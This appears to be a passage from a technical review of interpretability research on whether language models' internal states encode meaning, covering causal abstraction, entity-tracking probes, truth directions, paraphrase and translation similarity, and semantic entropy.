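*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's third condition. Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. The paper replies that neither one explains anything on its own, so a test for representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation. It also argues that a general account of representation shouldn't depend on a particular task. The first objection may be right about how to define representation, but errors are still useful evidence, because a state and an output that go wrong together are probably connected. The second objection is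 harder to reconcile with the swaps from Spanish to French, where the model used the information for some tasks but not others.

### A mapping that fits any algorithm

Every intervention on a property needs a mapping between the property and the numbers in the state. For a linear probe, the mapping is a direction. A more flexible mapping could find properties that a model stores in more complicated ways, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can also find almost any property researchers look for.

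They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. One of their examples is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The test has four steps:

1. Transform the states of two sentences with an invertible mapping.
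2. Replace the numbers that stand for the variable in one state with those from the other.
3. Transform the result back into a state and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the network gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that each input produces a different state at every layer, and that every possible output can be reached from some state at each layer. It also makes two technical assumptions, one about the set of inputs and one about the order of the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, for any algorithm with the same outputs as the network, some mapping makes the two match. Roughly, the mapping can identify the input from its state, work out what the algorithm would do, and return a state that makes the network produce that result, so the mapping itself carries out the computation that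 the researcher attributes to the network.

The researchers used a neural network with up to eight layers as the mapping. With it, they reached 100% agreement on the task with Juana and Kristi in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. This is strong evidence that a successful intervention proves little when the mapping is this powerful.

The usual reply is to limit the mapping's complexity, most often by requiring it to be linear. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to full agreement with the algorithm only after training, and agreement rose roughly as the model got better at the task. But they know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. Linear mappings sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so even these mappings may compute part of the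 answer themselves. There is also evidence that models store some properties non-linearly, and researchers who allow only linear mappings would miss those.

Testing the mapping on new material is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the mapping on some names and tested it on others, agreement was low. If the mapping had captured how the model tracks the giver, it should have worked for any names.

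The objection applies less to the Jacobian lens, because its matrices come from ordinary text and nobody fits them to the answers that a swap should produce. Gurnee and colleagues still chose the layers and the strength of the swaps, but those choices leave much less room for a false match than an eight-layer network does.

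## Do internal states represent the situation a text describes and whether a statement is true?

A model's internal states could encode both the situation a sentence describes and whether the sentence is true. For "John has three cats", the described situation matters if the model has to continue a story in which John goes out to buy cat food. Only the described situation resembles the sentence's truth conditions, the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A truth value contains far less information, since "Snow is white" and "Paris is in France" are both true but describe different situations.

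### Keeping track of beakers and chests

Some linguists model a text as an information state, the set of situations compatible with the text so far. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, give the example of a room with a chest, a key and an apple. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" rules out every situation in which the apple is in the chest, although it doesn't mention the apple.

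They looked for such information in BART and T5, two older transformers, after further training on two kinds of text. In Alchemy, people write instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. In TextWorld, a player of a text game explores rooms and handles objects. A linear probe used the internal states to predict whether statements such as "the chest is open" were true, false or (in TextWorld) undetermined given the text. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe got every statement right.

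| Basis for the answers | One beaker | All beakers | One TextWorld object or pair | Whole TextWorld situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5's internal states | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent outcome | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The low score for all beakers is roughly what one would expect from the score for single beakers. An Alchemy puzzle has seven beakers, and if each answer were independently correct 75.5% of the time, all seven would be correct about 14% of the time. The random network's score on single beakers is more sobering, because it is within 11 points of T5's.

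An intervention provides better evidence. Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts with the same opening, but one ended with the first beaker being drained and the other with the second. They then replaced T5's vectors for the description of the second beaker in the first text with those from the other text. Neither text describes emptying both beakers, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated from the combined vectors made sense if both were empty. With the original vectors for the two texts, the figures were 37.9% and 29.1%.

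*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tests the same idea on Alchemy, using a model's predictions instead of a probe, and reports contrary results. Adding descriptions of the true state to the training text improved both state prediction and language modelling, so the model had not learned all it could about the state from the instructions alone.

### Boards, programs and propositions

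Three later lines of work, now mainly of historical interest, tested whether models represent the situations that other kinds of text describe. In one, a 2022 study, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues used probes to read the Othello board from a transformer's states. When they edited the states to match a different board, the transformer's predicted moves changed to ones legal on that board. This makes it less likely that the probes were computing the board and the transformer was not.

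Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, and used probes to recover the robot's situation partway through a program. To check whether the probes were computing the effects of the commands, they redefined the commands, so that "turn left" might mean "turn right", and trained new probes to recover the resulting situations. The new probes did worse. A probe that computed the effects entirely on its own should have done equally well with either set of definitions.

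Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt studied texts such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Separate probes for names and jobs can find all four words but not who has which job. They identified a part of the model's internal state that links a name to its job, and combined it with the other probes to produce propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). These propositional probes, trained on simple templates, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Their output often matched the text when the model's own answers didn't, for example when an answer followed a gender stereotype.

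### Models that wait for the question

Unlike Greg's job, which never changes in these texts, the contents of boxes change in the texts that Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's vectors at the final "the".

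If the model updated a full record of the boxes' contents as it processed the text, that vector should show where each object is. For objects that the text mentioned, the probes identified the right location less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. Probes that only classified whether an object was in Box 1 were right almost 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model apparently gathers the contents of a box only once the text reaches a question about that box. The researchers also found no sign that it applies the instructions one after another in successive layers.

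This doesn't refute the 2021 results, because in BART and T5 each position in the input can attend to later positions. The vectors for a beaker's description at the start of a text can therefore reflect an instruction at the end. In CodeLlama, the vectors for earlier words can't change as the text continues. The Othello transformer has the same restriction, yet its states represented the whole board. One likely reason for the difference is that the next move in Othello could be anywhere, so nearly every square matters for predicting it. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their texts name each object, so the model can look it up later.

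The shortcut affects the model's answers. When a text says to remove an object, CodeLlama marks the object's word with a signal that makes the model less likely to name the object later, whichever box the question is about. This works in the standard test, where each object occurs only once. The researchers therefore wrote texts in which it should fail, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out:

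| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first text is a doubtful test because a person might also assume that the writer had mixed up the boxes. The failures on the other two texts are clear errors. Erasing the signal restored the missing object in 73% of CodeLlama's failures with the pills but only 24% of those with the peach, where the order of the instructions also matters.

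More recent behavioural results look better. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters can track objects in stories, and that large enough models do so more accurately than people. The result also holds for invented words and improbable objects, so familiar word combinations can't explain it. But a model could still use a shortcut to achieve high accuracy unless the stories include cases where the shortcut fails.

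### A direction for truth

Research on truth values usually starts with simple factual statements, half of them true. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Their method, mass-mean probing, averages the internal states of the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones:

*t* = mean state of true statements − mean state of false statements

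The vector *t* is the truth direction. The larger *t* · *h* is for a new statement's state *h*, the further the statement lies towards the true side. If the average states for true and false statements were (3, 1) and (1, 1), *t* would be (2, 0), so only the first number in *h* would affect the product. Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions also worked on new topics and sentence structures, and that changing states along them affected the models' judgements. They concluded that large enough models represent truth linearly.

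Negation showed that one direction wasn't enough. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler studied in 2024 why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on sentences with "not". They described the states with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

state ≈ average + τ × *g* + τ × *p* × *m*

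| Statement | τ, the sign of *g* | τ × *p*, the sign of *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

The direction *g* tracks whether a statement is true, and *m* tracks whether its place names belong together, regardless of any "not". The two always agree in affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on these learns their sum, *g* + *m*. On a true negated statement, *g* raises the probe's score and *m* lowers it. If *m* is longer than *g*, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true.

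In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested truth directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B on affirmative and negated statements. Each score is how often a direction ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal. The direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If the two directions have equal lengths, the component that changes sign under negation, *m*, is about 1.6 times as long as the component they share, *g*.

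The relative importance of *m* and *g* depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities got their negations almost perfectly backwards. At layer 7, *m* explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and *g* about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and in later layers *g* dominated. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe a transition from *m* to *g*, and a probe on an early layer may detect only that Paris and France go together.

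### How training could produce a truth direction

Ordinary training text doesn't label statements as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that distinguishing true statements from false ones can still help a model predict text, because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

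The support from real text is weak. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label also applies to events that an article correctly reports as not having happened.

To study the mechanism, they trained small transformers on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Either both attributes were correct or both were random. A model that can tell from the first attribute whether the sequence is correct or random predicts the second attribute better. When there are very many possible attributes, this lowers the average prediction loss by one bit per sequence if half the sequences are correct, but by only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

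A one-layer transformer learned to distinguish true from false sequences even when 99% of its training sequences were correct. It memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps, and true and false sequences became linearly separable after about 7,500. They never became separable when all the training sequences were correct.

The separation arises roughly because, in the trained network, the vectors for a subject and its usual attribute point in opposite directions along one important dimension. Attention averages the subject's vector with that of the attribute in the text. The two nearly cancel if the attribute is the usual one and leave a remainder if it isn't. Normalization then stretches short vectors more than long ones, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect. It also makes the model's prediction of the next attribute more confident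 when the previous attribute was correct.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the expected behaviour in Llama-3-8B, though they stress that large models may use other mechanisms. The correct word was 4.55 times as probable after true statements as after two false ones. Shifting the model's internal states at layer 11 towards the average for true statements tended to raise that probability, even after false statements.

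### Harder statements and less familiar facts

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether a truth direction also works for statements that take several steps to check. Probes trained on single facts about cities worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and", but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. The states still contained some of the relevant information, since a probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on the five-city lists, barely above chance. The two-city version allows a shortcut, because it can be checked as two separate facts.

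Probes trained on arithmetic showed a similar pattern. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on factual statements at layer 25. But probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

The truth direction also depended on wording. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the new direction was nearly at right angles to the old one. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They also didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so a low probe score could mean that a model can't do the task or that it encodes the result in some other way.

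Vicidomini, an independent researcher, studied fourteen models with up to about 3 billion parameters. For pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", he subtracted the model's internal state for one sentence from its state for the other, then took the main direction of these differences. This direction doesn't depend on which sentence in each pair is true, so he needed labels only to decide which end of it counts as true. He used the states at the full stop because the last words differ within each pair, and a direction found at those words could reflect the words instead of the truth value.

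On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, this direction scored between 0.616 and 0.876 depending on the model. A probe that could use the whole state scored between 0.644 and 0.903. Many of the facts are obscure, and the models completed only 26% to 42% of a sample correctly. On 45 pairs of facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B completed correctly, the single direction scored 0.938, compared with 0.792 on CounterFact.

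Vicidomini concludes that, within a model family, a single direction captures more of the truth signal in models that know more facts. His figures don't consistently support this. In both the Gemma and Granite families, the model that knew more facts had the larger gap between the single direction and the full probe. The comparison within Qwen2.5-1.5B supports a weaker claim, that true and false statements are easier to separate when the model knows the facts.

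### Truth, likelihood, assertion or confidence?

A direction that separates true from false statements could be tracking something that usually goes along with truth, such as how likely the statement's last word is. "France" is a much likelier ending than "Australia" for "The city of Paris is in", and correct sums have likelier endings than incorrect ones, so likelihood could also explain why a probe trained on arithmetic works on cities. But "Paris is not in Australia" is true even though its ending is unlikely, since a writer has little reason to mention Australia. A direction that classifies both affirmative and negated statements correctly must therefore track more than the likelihood of the last word.

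A truth direction could still track which claims are common in the training text. In the simulations by Ravfogel and colleagues, a "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject, so a widespread error would count as true. TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly, is a better test. Vicidomini's direction scored 0.656 on it and 0.795 on CounterFact in the same comparison. A direction that partly follows common beliefs would be expected to score lower on TruthfulQA, but so would any single direction, because TruthfulQA covers more varied topics.

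Another possibility is that a truth direction tracks what the current speaker would assert. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a truth direction to Gemma 3 27B's states for right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, after which wrong answers to basic science questions fell on the "factual" side of the direction.

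The researchers fitted a new direction to examples from both normal and opposite-day conversations. It gave consistent results for general knowledge, so the model's states contain factual information that doesn't depend on which answer the user wants. But its results reversed for some questions during role-play. After a conversation in which the model made spiritual claims about chakras and called itself a god, the direction still worked for basic science but classified wrong answers about chakras as factual. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped whenever the speaker changed.

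Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the states follow the role the model is playing. That fits the debate well, since the model's knowledge can't have changed with every turn. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had hardly any effect, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the effect. The study covers only a few conversations, and the effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in one with 4 billion.

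Confidence is harder to rule out. If the direction measured how sure a model is of its verdict, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" should get similar scores, because both are easy to judge, but they get opposite scores. The direction could still measure how strongly the model's information supports a statement. Scores would then be high for familiar truths, low for familiar falsehoods and somewhere in the middle for obscure claims. Consistent with this, Vicidomini found that scores for true and false statements about unfamiliar facts overlap. To separate this kind of support from truth, researchers would need false statements that the model has good evidence for. It would be surprising if a probe classified those statements correctly, since the model would have had no way to learn that they were false.

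### From one truth value to many worlds

Even a perfect truth direction would reveal little about what a sentence means. It would only separate true statements from false ones, so it would not distinguish "Snow is white" from any other true statement.

The probes for described situations come closer to truth conditions. If nothing changes during a text, its information state is the set of worlds in which all its sentences are true. But labelling statements as true, false or undetermined doesn't always identify that set. For example, "The chest is open or the door is open" leaves both "the chest is open" and "the door is open" undetermined. A text that mentions neither the chest nor the door gets the same labels, although only the first text rules out both being closed. These two statements allow four situations and 15 non-empty sets of situations, but only nine combinations of labels. Li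 and colleagues avoided this problem in Alchemy, where each text fits exactly one situation.

One way to look for truth conditions would be to stipulate different facts and see whether a truth reading changes as it should. A researcher could begin texts with "Suppose John has no cats", "Suppose John has one cat" and so on, follow each with the same sentence, and read the state at its end. The correct results would be:

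| Stipulated number of cats | At least one | At least two | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | true |

Comparing the columns would show which sentences have the same truth conditions and which entail which. The probe that produces the readings would have to be trained on other sentences, and its readings should also be correct for stipulations that contradict known facts. After "Suppose Paris is in Australia", the reading for "Paris is in the southern hemisphere" should change to true, and the reading for "Snow is white" should stay true. Changing only the part of the internal states that encodes the stipulation should change both the reading and the model's answer.

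Some such evidence exists. Poulis and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adding a premise before a statement shifted the truth reading. Models can still fail, as they did with the boxes and pills, where a model that removes the pill from every box gives the same answer for two different stipulated situations. The conversation about chakras raises another difficulty. When a text changes the truth reading, the model may have evaluated the statement in the situation the text describes, or it may have taken on the part of someone who would assert it. A stipulation that the speaker openly rejects, such as "Suppose Paris were in Australia, which it isn't", could separate these two explanations.

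## Do paraphrases and translations produce similar internal states?

A paraphrase describes the same situation in different words. If a model's internal states represent the situation, paraphrases should produce more similar states than unrelated sentences. The states will almost never be identical, and "close enough" isn't transitive, so similarity can only be a matter of degree. It varies between layers and depends heavily on what researchers compare the paraphrases with.

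A similarity score means little unless it is compared with the score for unrelated answers. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 99.1% to 99.5% between four models' answers and reference summaries, and concludes that the models were paraphrasing. But an entailment classifier found entailment in only 3.4% to 9.0% of cases, and neither entailment nor contradiction in 86% to 90%. If unrelated answers also score close to 99%, the high scores are not evidence that the answers and summaries mean the same thing.

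### Paraphrases and random sentences

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) paired each of about 2,000 short English sentences with a paraphrase by ChatGPT. One pair was "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". They represented each sentence by the vectors of its last three tokens, concatenated or averaged, because the last vector alone gave a weaker signal.

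Their main measure is how often sentences with similar states have paraphrases with similar states. It is 1 if every sentence's nearest neighbour stays the same after paraphrasing, and 0 for randomly paired sentences. In DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), the score was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and lower again at the last layer, where the model predicts the next word. *TokDrift* (2025) compares computer code before and after rewrites that change how it splits into tokens, and reports a similar drop at the last layer. The middle layers are therefore a better place to look for shared meaning than the final state, which the same-state test uses.

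This measure would still be 1 if paraphrasing moved every state by the same large amount. In a second, more direct test, the researchers ranked all the paraphrases for each sentence by the cosine between their states and the sentence's. At the best layer, the right paraphrase was among the top three 85% of the time, compared with about 0.15% for guessing.

### Paraphrases and lookalikes

Random sentences are easy to beat because they usually differ from the original in both words and meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used a harder comparison, with three sentences at a time:

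- Original: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- Paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- Lookalike: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the lookalike. If the distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, lookalikes caused errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Models trained to compare texts hardly ever failed when the lookalike was about a different person or place, but they still failed fairly often when only an attribute or a relation changed, as with "inside" and "outside".

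Success often dipped in the middle layers, which seems to contradict the results for DeepSeek-V3. Part of the discrepancy comes from the different comparison sentences, and some of the rest may come from differences between the models. Acevedo and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B, in which paraphrase similarity peaked earlier and then dipped.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, swapped the roles in 94 simple sentences and asked people to rate the same kinds of pairs. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, all now old. The table ranks four sentences by their similarity to "The lawyer saved the author".

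| Sentence | Rank in all four models | Rank for people |
|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | 1 | 3 (tied) |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | 2 | 1 (tied) |
| The attorney rescued the writer | 3 | 1 (tied) |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | 4 | 3 (tied) |

People ranked the sentences by who saved whom. In the models, the two sentences that reuse the original nouns and verb ranked highest, and the top one had the same grammar as the original but the opposite meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found a similar pattern for individual words in nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, where sharing a word form made states more similar than sharing a meaning did.

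This doesn't show that the models ignore roles. Denning and colleagues found little sign of roles in BERT's internal states, but they found that some of its attention heads distinguished roles well. Studies of negation also show that a difference can be small compared with the whole state and still affect the output. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that a single direction roughly separates affirmative from negated prompts at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B.

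*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) measured how negating a prompt changes the model's internal state at the last token. The changes were similar across prompts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean at layer 22. Subtracting the mean change from a negated prompt's state restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. So this change affects the model's answers, but it doesn't fully explain how the model handles negation.

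### Processing both sentences together

In all these experiments, the model processes each sentence separately. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, compared this with putting both sentences into one text. The test used sentence pairs from PAWS-X, which share almost all their words but only sometimes mean the same. Deng balanced the pairs so that the amount of shared wording did not predict whether they meant the same. The scores below show how often a method ranks a random pair with the same meaning above a random pair with different meanings, so 0.5 is chance.

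| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between separate states | 0.530 | 0.553 | 0.614 |
| Linear probe given both separate states | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.541 |
| Linear probe on the last state of the combined text | 0.897 | 0.915 | 0.950 |
| Same, with the second sentence replaced at random | 0.542 | 0.499 | 0.496 |

Deng concludes that a model computes whether two sentences mean the same thing when it processes them together, and that the answer isn't a property of their separate vectors. The second row of the table is weak evidence for this, because a linear probe couldn't detect a match even if the separate states contained all the necessary information. Suppose one number in each state is 1 for a flight to Rome and −1 for a flight to Paris. A probe that adds the two numbers scores matching pairs 2 or −2 and non-matching pairs 0. A random matching pair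 therefore scores higher than a non-matching one only half the time, and changing the probe's weights doesn't improve this.

More flexible networks can detect such matches. With about 49,000 labelled pairs, they scored between 0.68 and 0.87 on the separate states. The probe on the combined text did better with only about 1,200 pairs. This supports Deng's narrower claim that the separate states contain the information but it is hard to extract. Deng's code isn't public yet, so the results are hard to check.

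When Deng asked the models directly whether the sentences meant the same thing, Llama 3 and Mistral scored only about 0.61, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.960. The internal states of Llama 3 and Mistral distinguished the pairs much better than their answers did.

Deng also retrained text encoders on PAWS-X. This raised their scores on separate sentences to between 0.87 and 0.93, but their agreement with human similarity ratings on another collection fell from 0.87–0.90 to about 0.61. Training states to fit one standard of sameness can therefore make them fit another less well.

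### What translations share

A sentence and its translation usually have few tokens in common, so shared wording can't explain much of the similarity between their internal states. Acevedo and colleagues found that the similarity between the states of English sentences and their translations is low in the early layers and high in the middle layers, roughly as it is for English paraphrases.

They then averaged the vectors of each sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. If *X* is the vector for the English sentence and *T* is this average, they removed the part of *X* that points along *T*:

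*X* − (*X* · *T* / |*T*|²) *T*

After the sentence's own average was removed, the right English paraphrase was in the top three 66% of the time, down from 85%. Removing another sentence's average instead lowered the figure only to 83%. The average contains no English, so part of what makes English paraphrases similar is shared with other languages. Even so, this average and a similar one for grammar together accounted for at most about 40% of a state's squared length in the middle layers.

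Experiments that alter a model's internal states show that models use features shared between translations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including ones for smallness and for opposites, while other features depended on the language. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the prompt.

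Clément Dumas, Chris Wendler and colleagues had made similar swaps in 2024 using translation prompts. They could change either the concept or the output language without changing the other.

In the same year, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues proposed the "semantic hub" hypothesis, which is that a model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby states in its middle layers, whatever their language. Under this hypothesis, the model also uses the same space for code, images and sound. They found that translations had similar states in these layers, and that changing the states using English words predictably affected output in other languages.

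### Leaning on English

The shared space isn't neutral between languages. When Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the middle-layer states for Chinese text, it often produced English words. Wendler and colleagues had found the same in Llama 2, where an English word often became likely in the middle layers before the correct word in the target language.

In a model trained mostly on English, the tokens that best match an internal state may be English even if the state represents a concept common to many languages, so these matches are not enough to conclude that the model translates everything into English first. The Anthropic study found that features shared across languages had stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages. Output in those other languages relied more on language-specific features.

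Some processing also stays specific to a language. For instance, Claude still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish after Gurnee and colleagues' swap to French.

How similar a model's internal states are across languages also depends on its training. Deng's probes for matching sentences, trained only on English pairs, scored 0.745 to 0.818 on Chinese pairs in four models. Probes trained on Chinese pairs scored slightly higher, at 0.766 to 0.851. Both sets of scores were below the English scores. In GPT-2, which had no Chinese training, the Chinese result disappeared.

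A forum post, *Alignment from equivariance II*, proposes using consistency across languages as a sign of what a model means. A researcher would ask the model a yes-or-no question in English, have it translate the question into German, ask the German version, and check whether the answers agree. The post reports no experiments. Disagreement would be informative, but agreement could be weak evidence, since a model that says yes to everything would pass. A useful version would need some questions whose correct answer is yes and others whose correct answer is no, and translations by someone other than the model being tested.

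### Grouping answers by mutual entailment

To measure how certain a model is about an answer, researchers need to decide which of its answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question. This is a test for sameness of truth conditions, but it uses a classifier to judge entailment instead of comparing the answers across possible worlds. The context matters because "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that the capital of France is Paris.

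They sample several answers, group them, and add up the probabilities in each group. The semantic entropy is then

−(the sum of P(*c*) × ln P(*c*) over all groups *c*)

It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. Suppose the question is "How many cats does John have?" and a model answers "Two" with probability 0.5, "He has two cats" with 0.3 and "At least two" with 0.2.

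| How the judge groups the answers | Group probabilities | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 |
| "Two" with "He has two cats" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| All together | 1 | 0 |

The first grouping is clearly wrong, but the other two are defensible. If "two" means exactly two, "At least two" doesn't entail "two". But many linguists hold that "He has two cats" is literally true if he has three, and on that reading all three answers entail each other. The model's uncertainty is 0.50 or 0, depending on which reading the judge applies.

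Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a network trained to classify entailment, as the judge. On 300 answers they labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. That was accurate enough for semantic entropy to predict whether answers were correct better than the other methods they tested.

True mutual entailment is transitive, but a classifier's outputs may not be. The procedure relies on transitivity because it compares each new answer with only one member of each group. Suppose the classifier matches "He has two cats" with both "Two" and "At least two", but doesn't match those two answers with each other. If the procedure starts with "Two", it forms two groups and the entropy is 0.50. If it starts with "He has two cats", it puts all three answers in one group and the entropy is 0.

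In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect invented facts, including in longer texts such as biographies. Their judges included general-purpose language models as well as DeBERTa. A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes, but it must still apply one reading of "two".

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, argues that researchers should decide in advance which phrases to group together by meaning, then test the groups on new cases, because the groups don't come from the language model itself. In one of Dixon's examples, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After the prompt is reworded, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40, so the likelier phrase changes but the total for the urgent meaning stays at 0.60. In experiments with two models, the probabilities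 of such groups were largely stable when Dixon paraphrased the prompt, but they changed with the order of the evidence.

### Auditing vectors that replace reasoning

Seddik and Fard apply the same idea to internal states. They require vectors that replace reasoning to agree if and only if the answers mean the same. They audited three methods that need no extra training, using five models and 23 kinds of reasoning task. They also audited three trained methods, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, using two small models on school mathematics.

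| Requirement | Methods without training | CODI and SIM-CoT | CoLaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector can replace the written reasoning | fail | pass | fail |
| It keeps only what the answer needs | fail | fail | fail |
| It differs when answers differ in meaning | fail | pass | pass |
| It reflects the range of meanings the model might express | fail | pass | pass |

For the third requirement, Seddik and Fard fitted a linear map from each vector to a text-embedding model's vectors for the answers. They checked, on new questions from the same task, whether the mapped vector was closer to a question's own answers than to another question's. To pass, a method had to do better than the embedding of the question alone. The ordinary final state at the question's last token didn't, so in this test it added nothing about the answer's meaning beyond what the question's wording provided.

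The passing results depend on the embedding model used to represent meaning. Rizwan and colleagues' results suggest that such a model could miss a difference as small as "inside" versus "outside".

The audit also left out lexical invariance, Seddik and Fard's term for the requirement that vectors match when answers mean the same thing. Each method they studied produces only one vector per question, so they had no differently worded versions of an answer to compare, and they write that the property has no measure yet. The test in the fourth row instead checks whether a vector shows that the model's sampled answers fall into more than one group by meaning.

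## Do different models represent the same meaning in the same way?

Two language models can produce very different states for the same text. One state may have 4,096 numbers and the other 6,656. Even if the lengths match, the third number in one state has no special connection with the third number in the other, so the cosine between the two states is meaningless. Another approach is to ask whether two models that give the same next-token probabilities after every text must also have similar states.

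### Stretching the states

A token's score is the product of the state and the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose two contexts have the states (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a token has the row (2, 3). Its scores are 2 and 5. Now multiply the first number in every state by 10 and the second by 0.1, and do the reverse to every token's row. The states become (10, 0) and (10, 0.1), the row becomes (0.2, 30), and the scores are still 2 and 5. Every probability stays the same, but the angle between the states changes:

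| Factors for the two numbers | States | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| 10 and 0.1 | (10, 0) and (10, 0.1) | about 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 10 | (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 10) | about 0.01 |

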